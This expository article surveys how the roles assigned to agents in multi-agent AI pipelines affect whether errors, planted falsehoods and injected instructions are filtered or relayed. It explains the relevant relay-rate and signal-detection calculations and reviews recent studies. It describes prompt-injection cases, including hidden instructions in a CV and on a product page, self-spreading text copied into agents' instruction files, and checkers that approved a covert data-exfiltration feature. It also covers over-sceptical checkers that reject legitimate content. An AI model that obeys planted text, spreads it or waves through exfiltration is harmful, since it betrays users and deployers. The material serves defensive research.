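# How the role given to an AI agent affects whether it filters or relays errors and malicious content

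## Agent pipelines, roles and trust in received text

In a multi-agent pipeline, the output of one AI agent becomes the input of the next. Each agent is a language model that carries out one part of a larger task, following instructions and often using tools such as web search. For example, one agent might gather documents, another write a report from them and a third review the report before a person reads it. Developers use such pipelines for research, customer service and programming, and they normally tell each agent what its job, or role, is. The text that agents exchange can contain mistakes or material that an outsider put there on purpose. Whether an agent removes such content or passes it along may depend on its role, but a role consists of several separate things, and working out which of them makes the difference takes some care.

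### Agents, handoffs and the usual roles

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a goal. In an agent built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. They distinguish agents from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls, but add that errors cascade through workflows too. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of how agents reason and cooperate, use the word "agent" more loosely and count fixed sequences as multi-agent systems. The looser usage is convenient for studying what passes down a chain, because agents and workflows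 pass text along in the same way.

A developer gives an agent its instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the task. The part that states the agent's job is the role description, and it can be very short. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, which documents part of its programming tool Claude Code, includes a sample code reviewer whose whole system prompt is two sentences. One names the job, and the other asks for specific feedback on quality, security and good practice.

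A handoff is any passing of text or data from one agent to the next. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, to mean passing control of a conversation to a specialist agent, which then writes the reply. It contrasts this with a manager that calls a specialist, such as a summariser, but stays responsible for the reply. Both are handoffs in the wider sense, because text passes between agents in each case. Agents earlier in the chain than a given agent are upstream of it, and later ones are downstream.

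Liu and colleagues sort the generic roles into leaders, workers, critics, keepers of memory and facilitators of communication. For following a claim down a chain it helps to divide the workers more finely:

| Role | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The whole task, later the reports of its sub-agents | Sub-tasks, and usually the final answer |
| Collector | Web pages, files, search results | Notes or extracts |
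| Summariser | A long text | A shorter one |
| Writer | Notes and summaries | A draft |
| Aggregator | Reports from several agents | One combined answer |
| Reviewer | A draft | Comments, sometimes a corrected draft |
| Verifier | A claim or draft, sometimes with its source | A verdict |

Collectors, summarisers, writers and aggregators have relaying roles because they gather, shorten, rewrite or combine text. Reviewers and verifiers have checking roles because they judge it. The orchestrator does not fit well in either group. It divides the task, delegates the parts to sub-agents and assembles their results. In the arrangement Reid and colleagues describe, the sub-agents generally cannot see the full task, so the orchestrator also decides how much each of them knows.

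Designers add checking roles hoping they will stop errors from spreading, a benefit Liu and colleagues attribute to critics. Many pipelines have few other ways to stop errors. In what the survey calls cascading pipelines, agents work in sequence and pass intermediate results downstream "with limited revision".

A "reviewer" agent may judge text or modify it, and the difference affects what later agents receive. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes additions to a security guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. The paper separates a verifier, which passively evaluates what other agents produce, from a refiner, which modifies it. It adopts these terms to make threat modelling clearer, and notes that popular agent frameworks do not explicitly define such roles. A verifier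 leaves the text unchanged and adds a judgment, so a fault it detects stays in the text until another agent, a program or a person acts on the verdict. A refiner can remove the fault itself, but it can also introduce one or lose information. In one of the paper's scenarios, a protective filter drops a detail of context while cleaning up a database query, and the database then returns the wrong data.

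### Why received text is a problem

A language model receives its own instructions, the user's request and another agent's output as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. It therefore has a less reliable way to tell these sources apart than an employee has to tell a stranger's letter from the boss's.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. An attacker could once type a database command into an ordinary web form and have the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which mark part of the input as data that the database engine can never interpret as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text so far and don't distinguish data from instructions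 at that level. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection, because the model has followed text in the material it was reading as an instruction.

Developers do try to supply the missing boundary. They train models to give priority to instructions from the proper source, they mark off outside material, and they run detectors over it. David C regards all of this as an overlay on a technology that does not itself make the distinction, which can lower the risk and probably never remove it. (He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on his behalf.)

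Training gives models tendencies to follow some text and discount other text, and a role description might plausibly shift these tendencies in either direction. An instruction to be sceptical could make an agent less ready to accept the text it receives, while an instruction to summarise faithfully could make it more ready to reproduce that text.

David C writes about obedience, but the same problem applies to belief, because a sentence does not prove who wrote it or whether anyone checked it. The word "verified" in front of a claim is more text, which a careful checker, a careless summariser or an attacker could equally well have written. The receiving agent lacks provenance, a record of where a claim came from and who checked it, and can trust such a record only as far as something other than the message confirms it.

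Claude Code has a partial remedy. A sub-agent may have read files or web pages that the user never saw, and Anthropic warns that these can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation. The software scans each sub-agent's final report for passages that imitate its own system messages and neutralizes them. It also delivers the report under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside do not carry the user's authority. The scan does not judge whether content is malicious, and it leaves false claims in ordinary prose unchanged. The header is also just text, so the model still has to decide whether to follow it. By contrast, ordinary software enforces the permission checks on the main agent's tools, whatever the model has concluded.

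### What a role assignment bundles together

OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes an agent as a package of a model, instructions, tools, guardrails (automatic checks on what goes in or comes out) and the other agents to which it can delegate. OpenAI advises developers to split one agent into several when part of the work needs different tools or a different approval policy. Assigning a new role therefore tends to change several parts of this package at once, not only the agent's job title.

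One factor is the wording of the role description. A researcher can replace "you are a verifier" with "you are a collector" in the system prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

An agent can make a grounded check, one against the original source, only if it can reach that source, however its role is worded. Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only what the system gives it or lets it fetch. A typical Claude Code sub-agent works in its own context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) and returns only a summary, so the agent that receives the summary has not seen the files behind it. Liu and colleagues describe a simulated law firm in which a secretary agent summarises each consultation and a boss agent then evaluates the service. If the boss reads only the summary, it cannot notice advice that the secretary left out or improved.

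Agents also differ in what they can do with a text. An agent may be able to comment on it, edit it, block it from going further, or act on it by running a program or spending money. The name of the role is a poor guide to these powers. Anthropic's documentation contains three sample agents called "code-reviewer". The first can only read and search files. The second can also run commands on the user's computer. The third has no tool list, and under Claude Code's rules an agent without one inherits every tool available to sub-agents, including those that edit files. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt treat the general problem as a distinct threat, in which a verifier starts to carry out tasks because it has inherited permissions that nobody meant it to have.

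The fourth component is the agent's position in the pipeline. A collector reads raw material from outside, with its odd formatting and hidden text. A reviewer at the end reads prose that two or three agents have already polished, and what it lets through goes straight to the user. An orchestrator's mistakes reach all its sub-agents at once.

If an experiment finds that verifiers stop more false claims than collectors do, there are several possible explanations. The verifier's prompt may have asked it to doubt claims, or the verifier may have had access to the source, the power to reject claims, or a position at the end of the pipeline rather than the beginning. A developer who responds to the result by writing "verifier" into a prompt could be copying the one component that had no effect. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change one component and hold the other three constant.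 The experiments also have to hold the underlying model constant, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers assign a different model to each agent, and a stronger model in the checking role could also explain the difference.

### What can spread

The faults that travel down a pipeline are of different kinds, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

The simplest kind is an honest factual error. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books the lorries. Each later agent does its job competently, but on a false premise. An error can also arise in the handoff itself. In another of their hypothetical cases, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation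 is "stable", which to engineers means out of immediate danger, and an agent that writes public announcements tells residents that the power is back to normal. A claim's status can also change while its wording stays the same. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) uses the term "verification-status laundering" for a handoff that keeps an unverified claim but drops the note that it was unverified, which can happen without an attacker.

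A planted false claim may look the same as an honest error when it reaches an agent. But the person who planted it can word it to sound plausible and post it on several websites, so that an agent that checks a second source finds the same claim there.

A planted instruction is meant to change what an agent does, and the agent can sometimes recognize it from its wording alone. If a product description contains a sentence telling AI systems what to recommend, an agent can see that it is suspicious without knowing anything about the product. But an agent can spot a false figure only if it knows the true one, or at least knows enough for the false one to look odd.

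Slant is harder to identify. Reid and colleagues describe a panel of agents planning a product launch. One agent that strongly prefers social-media campaigns speaks early, the others go along with it, and the final plan omits trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the product better. Such a plan may contain no false sentences, so a checker that reviews it claim by claim could approve all of it and miss the faults in selection and emphasis.

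### An example

Suppose a school wants to buy air purifiers and sets up three agents: a collector, a writer and a reviewer. The collector reads a manufacturer's web page, a laboratory test and a parents' forum. On the forum, someone says they heard that the manufacturer recalled this model last spring, but there was no recall.

The collector records "recalled last spring (forum post, unconfirmed)". The writer, told to produce a concise page, changes this to "The manufacturer recalled this model last spring." The reviewer sees only the draft, finds the sentence clear and consistent with the rest, and approves it. The school therefore receives the rumour as fact, though no agent has clearly violated its instructions.

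Any of the three agents could have filtered the claim. The collector could have searched for a recall notice and dropped the claim when it found none. The writer could have passed the claim on but kept the word "unconfirmed". The reviewer could have checked a public register of recalls if it had a tool for that. Without one, it could reasonably do no more than object that the sentence had no source. If the reviewer is a verifier in Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's sense, the sentence then stays in the draft until something acts on the objection, whereas a refiner would delete or reword it.

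If the recall had been real, a reviewer that deleted every unsourced sentence would have removed the most useful fact on the page. Judging a filter therefore requires both the relay rate, which is the probability that a fault in an agent's input remains in its output, and the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the agent rejects or alters something correct.

The manufacturer's page might also contain an instruction, hidden from human visitors, for AI systems to present the product favourably. The collector might ignore the instruction. It might copy it into its notes, where the writer will read it, or copy it with a warning, which helps only if the warning is kept at the next handoff. Or it might comply and leave the poor laboratory result out of its notes. In that case the instruction never reaches the writer, so a scanner that searches the notes for hidden commands finds nothing,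 and a researcher who counted copied instructions would record that the collector had filtered it out. The writer still recommends the purifier, working from notes that omit the test.

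## How to calculate what survives a chain

If the rate at which each agent in a pipeline passes on faults is known, a short calculation gives the share of faults that reaches the end and shows how much adding a checker would help. The calculation depends on assumptions that real pipelines often break, and several published models are designed to avoid some of them.

### The recursion

Suppose the text at each handoff is either faulty or sound, and let e(k) be the probability that the text entering agent k is faulty. Two rates describe what the agent does with it. One is its relay rate, written r(k). The other is its introduction rate, i(k), the probability that the agent turns sound text into faulty text, for example by misreading a number. The output can be faulty only because the agent kept a fault or because it made one, so

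e(k+1) = e(k)·r(k) + (1 − e(k))·i(k)

If a text containing a fault passes through three relaying agents that each have a relay rate of 0.95 and never introduce faults, the fault survives with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. Replacing one of the three with a checker that has a relay rate of 0.2 lowers the probability to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 18%.

A verifier that recognises 80% of faults has a relay rate of 0.2 if the system acts on its verdicts and 1 if it doesn't. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same pattern for a filter that screens the claims in messages between agents. With its strictest settings, the filter kept about 94% of final outputs free of a planted falsehood. When the researchers left the screening on but removed the step that blocks rejected claims or sends them back, 3% of outputs were free of it, compared with 2% without the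 filter.

The order of the three factors doesn't change their product, so the fault survives with probability 18% whether the checker comes first, second or last. This holds as long as each agent's relay rate is the same at every position and the agents succeed or fail independently. It also applies only to faults present at the start, since a checker cannot remove a mistake introduced after it. Suppose 10% of incoming texts are faulty and each of the two relaying agents also spoils 2% of the sound texts it receives. Then 5.6% of the final texts are faulty if the checker comes first, compared with 2.5% if it comes last.

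Small introduction rates matter a lot in long chains. If every agent has the same two rates, e(k) approaches i/(1 − r + i), the level at which agents remove faults as fast as they create them. For relaying agents with r = 0.95 and i = 0.02, this level is 29%. A chain of ten such agents that starts from perfect text ends with a fault about 15% of the time.

### The cost of false alarms

The recursion does not include the false-alarm rate, so it captures only some false alarms. It counts a true sentence that an agent "corrects" into a false one, because the agent has introduced a fault, but e(k) does not count the gap left when a checker blocks a correct message.

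Suppose 1,000 messages reach a checker and 50 of them are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The share of wrong messages falls from 5% to just over 1%, which may be worthwhile. However, only 40 of the 135 flagged messages are wrong. A person who reviews the flagged messages will find no error in about seven in ten, and a pipeline that deletes them all loses 95 correct messages.

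These proportions depend heavily on how common faults are. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were wrong, the same checker would flag 240, and two-thirds of its objections would be justified. In the original example, a second checker of the same quality, placed after the first, receives 865 messages, of which only 10 are wrong. It removes 8 wrong messages and about 86 correct ones, whereas the first removes 40 wrong messages and 95 correct ones. A more suspicious checker may only have a lower threshold for objecting, which catches more faults and rejects more correct messages without distinguishing between them any better.

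### Faults that change form

The relay rate is probably not constant, because agents rewrite what they pass on. In the air-purifier example, the collector noted that the recall claim came from an unconfirmed forum post, but the writer stated it as fact. A checker would probably catch the claim much more easily in the collector's version.

Suppose the checker lets through 10% of claims marked as unconfirmed but 60% of claims stated as fact, and the writer drops the marking 90% of the time. The checker's position now matters a great deal, because 10% of the rumours get through if it reads the collector's notes, but 55% do if it reads the writer's draft (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1).

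One remedy is to give each agent a table of rates, with a row and a column for every kind of fault. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in their REPA model, described in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They track factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. They run each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and a language model scores how much the two runs differ at each agent's input and output.

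They use these scores to fit two maps for each agent. The first describes how the inserted error and the outputs of upstream agents combine to form the agent's input. The second describes how a difference in the agent's input becomes a difference in its output, including cases where one kind of fault turns into another. To make a prediction, they start from the measured size of the inserted error and apply the maps in the order the agents run.

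The separation helps when comparing roles. A reviewer's output may be clean because the reviewer removes errors or because few errors reached it, and only the response map describes the reviewer itself. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and tried to locate it from the damage. A related diagnostic, which subtracts damage inherited from upstream, found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only local changes.

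REPA's main test was to predict how much the final output would change relative to the size of an inserted error. The researchers ranked their experimental conditions by the predicted and measured values of this ratio. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order, averaged 0.84 over three models. Direct regression, which predicts the final output from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

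REPA was much better than direct regression at ordering the changes, but hardly better at predicting their actual size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Neither method predicts the probability of a wrong answer. Part of REPA's lead probably comes from using information about where the error entered, since direct regression used a single map for all the insertion points in a workflow. The scoring was not fully blind, because the model that compared the runs received information about the inserted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

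Yu and colleagues obtained these results with three Qwen models in six workflows on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The workflows use different role prompts, but the researchers never changed an agent's role while keeping its position in the workflow. A response map therefore describes a particular agent in a particular position and cannot show how much of the response is due to the role.

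### Faults that several agents miss

Two checkers that each let through 20% of faults would together let through 4% if their misses were independent. Misses are seldom independent, because agents often run on the same model or read the same misleading source. If 15 out of every 100 faults look right to both checkers, the first lets through those 15 and 5 others. The second catches nearly all of the 5 but none of the 15, so it only reduces the share of faults that survive from 20% to about 15%.

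Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on common exposure, though not on shared blind spots. When they put an error into one agent's input, final-answer accuracy fell by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Some of this gap must come from the larger number of agents exposed. But common exposure also removes a safeguard, since no agent receives a clean copy of the input, which might lead it to contradict the others.

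The model in *From Spark to Fire* deals with agents that hear the same claim from several others, and it assumes independence at exactly this point. Xie and colleagues say that an agent has adopted a falsehood if its output states the falsehood or depends on it, and they do not count mentions that reject it. The adoption probability s of an agent changes from one round to the next as follows:

s(next) = (1 − δ)·s + (1 − s)·[1 − (1 − β·s₁)·(1 − β·s₂)·…]

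Here s₁, s₂, … are the adoption probabilities of the agents whose messages the reader sees. The transmission rate β is the chance that a message from an adopter persuades the reader, and δ is the rate at which adopters give up the falsehood. The bracket is the chance that at least one message succeeds. With β = 0.37, one adopter persuades a reader 37% of the time, and four adopters persuade it 84% of the time (1 − 0.63⁴). If the reader would accept or reject all four messages for the same reason, the true figure would be closer to 37%.

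Xie and colleagues first fitted β and δ to the spread of a random codeword among five agents, in 20 trials for each arrangement. They obtained a β of 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star with a central agent and 0.37 in a fully connected group. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no grounds to doubt it, and these values measure copying rather than how often agents would relay a false claim. The researchers later fitted the model to logs of attacks on six agent frameworks. The fit was looser, and β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. Two of the frameworks are chains, and their values were 0.593 and 0.985, so the arrangement of agents evidently does not determine β by itself.

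They also derive a warning sign for early growth, βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication network, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. The test is of little use for pipelines because nothing feeds back in a one-way chain, so ρ(A) is zero and the warning never appears, however faithfully the agents copy. Yet the codeword reached 92% coverage in the chain by the last round.

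The model uses one β and one δ for the whole system, so it averages out any difference between a writer and a reviewer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it captures variation by role only indirectly. In their experiments, they planted an outdated notice in the first agent's own instructions. Every agent adopted it in five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. In the sixth, a chain that also had a reviewer, an average of 89% of agents did. Calling an agent a reviewer therefore does not guarantee that it will filter errors. But the reviewers in the two chains saw only what earlier agents had produced, so perhaps no reviewer could have done better there, whatever its instructions.

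### Estimating the rates from real exchanges

An agent's relay rate is an average over many exchanges, some much riskier than others. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the risk in each exchange separately in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They distinguish three cases. In propagation, the receiver adopts the sender's wrong answer. In correction, it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. In the third case, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which is what the introduction rate measures. In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. The new model, IE-Prop, allows for a receiver that does well because it has noticed a mistake.

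IE-Prop works on finished transcripts. A neural network takes in the question, the sender's and receiver's roles, and their two messages. It outputs two estimates of how much the exchange changes the log-odds of an error by the receiver, one for if the sender was right and one for if the sender was wrong. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) IE-Prop weights the two numbers using the estimated probability that the sender was wrong, adds a baseline score for the receiver, and converts the sum into the probability that the receiver is wrong. At the next handoff, the receiver becomes the sender, and this probability is used as its risk of error.

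For an agent with one sender, the recursion above does this calculation exactly, using new values of r and i for each exchange. IE-Prop averages log-odds instead of probabilities, which takes less computation when an agent has many senders but gives somewhat different results. Suppose the receiver's baseline log-odds are zero, the exchange adds 2 to them if the sender was wrong and subtracts 2 if the sender was right, and the sender's risk is 30%. The recursion then gives the receiver a risk of 35%, and IE-Prop gives 31%.

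Ganguly and colleagues trained and tested IE-Prop on transcripts from three four-agent arrangements, using small Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on school mathematics, medical examination questions and questions about web text. They measured how often it assigned a higher risk to a wrong final answer than to a right one. On the mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop beat an estimator that used only the receiver's side of the exchange in 46 of 54 comparisons, with average gains between 0.015 and 0.123 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sender's message therefore carries information about whether the receiver made an error.

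It is less clear whether IE-Prop has learned to tell propagation from correction. Ganguly and colleagues tested this by giving the model the true state of each sender, and then the opposite state. In the hierarchical arrangement, the model predicted better with the false states. Extra training on the true states fixed this, and ordinary predictions stayed about as accurate as before. A model can therefore predict errors well even when its two numbers do not measure what they are supposed to. The researchers describe the learned effects as associations, not causes. The network's input includes the role descriptions, but no experiment varied them.

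In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measure how much of each agent's text is unsupported instead of classing the text as right or wrong. They split every response into single claims, score each claim from 0 to 1 against reference facts and a language model's judgment, and average the scores. In their model, each agent's score is a fixed multiple of the previous agent's score, plus a contribution from the prompt and some random variation. Our recursion has the same form when written as e(k+1) = (r − i)·e(k) + i, and both settle at a steady level when the multiple is smaller than 1.

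Three quantities describe how the hallucination score changes along a chain: the relative change at each handoff, the total change from first agent to last, and the amplification factor, which is the last score divided by the first. In 250 runs with three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of about 0.64. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Tracking individual claims helps explain why both fell. Agents corrected or weakened a claim in 54.6% of transitions and made it worse in 7.3%, but in another 15.2% they deleted the claim or "corrected" a true one. A chain can therefore lower its hallucination score partly by dropping claims, and the amplification factor does not show this.

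The main experiments were 500 runs on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and varied the length of the chain but not the agents' roles. The models also seem to have run in a fixed order. GPT-5.3's average score across all its outputs matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's matches the average for third agents equally closely. If GPT-5.3 always wrote the first version and LLaMA always wrote the third, the falling score could reflect a difference between the two models as much as any benefit from passing the text along.

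## What the wording of a role changes

The cleanest test of a role's wording would change only the agent's title and keep its model, input and position the same. Several studies come close, but they instead add a sentence or a paragraph to the agent's instructions, give it a different goal, or replace its whole persona.

Ready-made role prompts may not isolate the effect of wording. In the debate prompts of *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an evidence reader can consult the supporting text, while agents without access to it have to rely on their role and the debate history. Comparing them would test the effect of access to evidence as well as the effect of wording.

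### Threshold and discrimination

If a checker rejects more false claims after an instruction to be sceptical, it may have become better at discriminating between true and false claims, or it may only have lowered its threshold for objecting to any claim. The relay rate falls in both cases, so a test also has to measure the false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two effects. It treats the checker as if it gave every message a suspicion score and rejected those above a cut-off. Faulty messages tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. A change of threshold moves the cut-off and leaves the groups where they are, whereas better discrimination moves the groups apart. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is

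d′ = z(share of faulty messages rejected) − z(share of correct messages rejected)

z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A checker that rejects both kinds of message equally often has a d′ of 0, however many it rejects.

The checker in the earlier example caught 80% of wrong messages and rejected 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. If a new instruction only lowers its threshold until it rejects 30% of correct messages, it will catch about 95% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 messages are wrong, it will then stop 47 of them instead of 40, but it will also reject 285 correct messages instead of 95. If the instruction instead raised d′ to 3, the checker could catch 48 of the 50 and still reject only 95 correct messages.

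### Telling a model to doubt everything

*Cognitive Inception* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far wording can move the threshold. The study asked GPT-4o to distinguish AI-generated images and videos from authentic ones. Its sceptical prompt told the model to question whatever it saw and treat it as a generated fake, whether or not it was one. The videos came from two test sets, AEGIS and Forensics-Bench, and the images came from Forensics-Bench.

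With this prompt alone, the model caught all the fakes but accepted at most 1% of the authentic items. Its relay rate was therefore zero, but it was useless as a filter. The overall accuracy on images does not reflect this failure. Because about 70% of the images were fake, rejecting almost every image gave an accuracy of 70%, slightly higher than the 69% with a plain prompt.

The prompt did have one useful effect in a separate test on AEGIS videos, where the sceptical model mentioned more visual details, and these matched the benchmark's own explanations more closely. However, all the videos in this test were fake. The model evidently searched them more thoroughly, but when it searched an authentic video just as thoroughly, it still called the video fake.

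Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second sceptic, which ran on a different model and saw the first one's arguments without the picture. It judged each argument valid, invalid or undecided, and sent undecided ones back for more visual evidence. The system called an item fake if at least one of the original arguments survived. Applying the formula for d′ to the published rates gives these results:

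| Test | Setting | Fakes rejected | Authentic items rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS videos | Plain prompt | 19% | 1% | 1.4 |
| | Sceptical prompt alone | 100% | 99% | – |
| | Both sceptics | 56% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Forensics-Bench videos | Plain prompt | 55% | 5% | 1.8 |
| | Sceptical prompt alone | 100% | 100% | – |
| | Both sceptics | 84% | 8% | 2.4 |
| Forensics-Bench images | Plain prompt | 56% | 2% | 2.2 |
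| | Sceptical prompt alone | 100% | 100% | – |
| | Both sceptics | 86% | 49% | 1.1 |

(The formula gives no usable value where a checker rejects every fake.)

The two sceptics together discriminated better than the plain prompt on the Forensics-Bench videos. On AEGIS they caught nearly three times as many fakes, but most of that gain could come from a lower threshold for calling something fake. Because the published rates are rounded, the plain prompt's true d′ could be between 1.3 and 1.7. On images, discrimination got much worse, and the system rejected almost half of the authentic ones. Its accuracy still rose from 69% to 76% because most of the images were fake, so rejecting more of them raised the score.

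In most pipelines, the majority of messages are probably sound, so excessive doubt does more harm there than on a test set full of fakes. *Four Bridges* (2026) illustrates this harm with a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the other three. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the uninformed agents that expressed doubt about its warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that did not. Even recent models often expressed such doubt, Claude Opus 5 in 84% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65%.

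This is a correlation, and something else about the doubtful agents may have led them into the room. The data do not support the explanation that the group's plan had already assigned them to the room, giving them a reason to dispute the warning. Only 15 of the 237 uninformed agents had been assigned to it when the first warning arrived, and 20% of those expressed doubt, compared with 54% of the others.

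### Telling a model that information may be wrong

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested much milder wording with both true and false information. Three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five turns. Before each discussion, one copy, all three or none received a passage about the question, which was true in some debates and false in others. The researchers then repeated the debates with an extra sentence in the prompt saying that the additional information might be unreliable.

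The test covered three models on factual, moral and common-sense questions. When all three agents had read the false passage, the sentence improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type. The largest gain was 18 percentage points when the agents voted on the answer and 28 points when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. These gains recovered part of the lost accuracy, since the false passage had lowered accuracy by 14 to 47 points when all three agents read it.

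When only one agent had read the false passage, the sentence helped less often. When the agents voted, it raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on the common-sense questions and, for one model, on the moral questions. In the other combinations of model and question type, the two agents that had not read the passage already outvoted the one that had, so accuracy had little room to rise.

When the passage was true or absent, the instruction changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can use the instruction without knowing whether the information is reliable. However, each comparison used a single run of about 100 to 180 questions, so it could have missed a real loss of a few points.

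The sentence may have made agents better at telling false passages from true ones, since it helped against false passages and did not measurably hurt with true ones. It may instead have made them give less weight to every passage, which could produce nearly the same results. In tests of single agents, a false passage lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on moral questions by 43 points, and the gap between false and true passages was never more than 44 points for any model or task. The true passage therefore raised this model's accuracy by at most about a point, so ignoring it would have barely lowered its accuracy.

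The factual questions are a somewhat better test, because true passages helped all three models on them by at least a few points. The sentence still helped two of the models when every agent had read a false passage, but not the third. Giving less weight to a report often matters more in a pipeline, because an agent usually reads another agent's report to learn something it doesn't already know. The writer in the air-purifier example couldn't make up for discounting everything in the collector's notes, because it has nothing else to write from.

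How an instruction expresses doubt still seems to matter. The prompt that made GPT-4o reject authentic videos specified the conclusion, whereas the sentence in the debates mentioned a possibility and left the conclusion to the agents. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Adding an agent with a checking role worked less well than adding the sentence. Becker and colleagues tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, in debates where one of the three agents had read the false passage. The verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy. For two of the models, it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 and 8 points. The researchers attribute this to timing, since the debaters had already stated their answers when the list arrived.

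### Warning a model about a specific danger

A role description can also name the fault that an agent should look for. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied text that persuades an agent to adopt it and pass it on. The agents exchanged messages in pairs. Each agent could edit a file that formed part of its own instructions, so it could adopt the text permanently by copying it into this file. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added a paragraph to the receiving agent's file that warned it about patterns of thought that spread themselves.

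The warning stopped the spread almost completely. Without it, agents that carried the text in their instruction file passed it on in 55% of encounters. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new versions of the text against warned agents. In many encounters, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its file. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They do not say in the main text which models they used for this one, so the result may not apply equally to both.

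The warning probably worked so well because self-copying text has to contain an instruction to copy it, and a warned agent can recognise that instruction from the wording alone. A similar warning about false figures would probably help much less, because they carry no such sign.

The main results cover infections but not false alarms, so they do not show whether the agents resisted only malicious instructions. An orchestrator might legitimately ask every sub-agent to save a new privacy rule and include it in any task the sub-agent delegates. This request has the same form as the text in the experiment. Before adopting such a warning, a developer would want to know how often warned agents refuse legitimate requests like this one.

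### Telling a checker that it is the only one

A sentence can also change what a checker believes about the rest of the pipeline. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, and a checker that expects other checkers to follow might likewise check less carefully. Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, tested this in a software pipeline of five agents. One sorted requests from outside, one wrote the code, a security scanner and a reviewer then examined it, and an approver decided whether to release it. The request was for a feature that would secretly send confidential data to an outside address. The data were invented, and the release was simulated.

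Sidot wrote two versions of the checkers' prompts. One said that the agent was the only security control, and the other said that it was one of several. Neither asked for extra care, and the same three checkers were present in both versions. Sidot ran each version 60 times and counted how often each checker objected to the code or asked for changes:

| Checker | Model | Told it was the only control | Told it was one of several | p |
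|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Reviewer | GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Approver | Mistral Large | 7% | 3% | 0.58 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. All three checkers blocked more often when told they were alone, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The scanner's results are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 6 percentage points in its blocking rate to an increase of about 28. Its blocking rate in the "one of several" version also rose from 20% to 30% as the sample grew. Sidot calls the effect weak and estimates that confirming it would take a sample of about 300.

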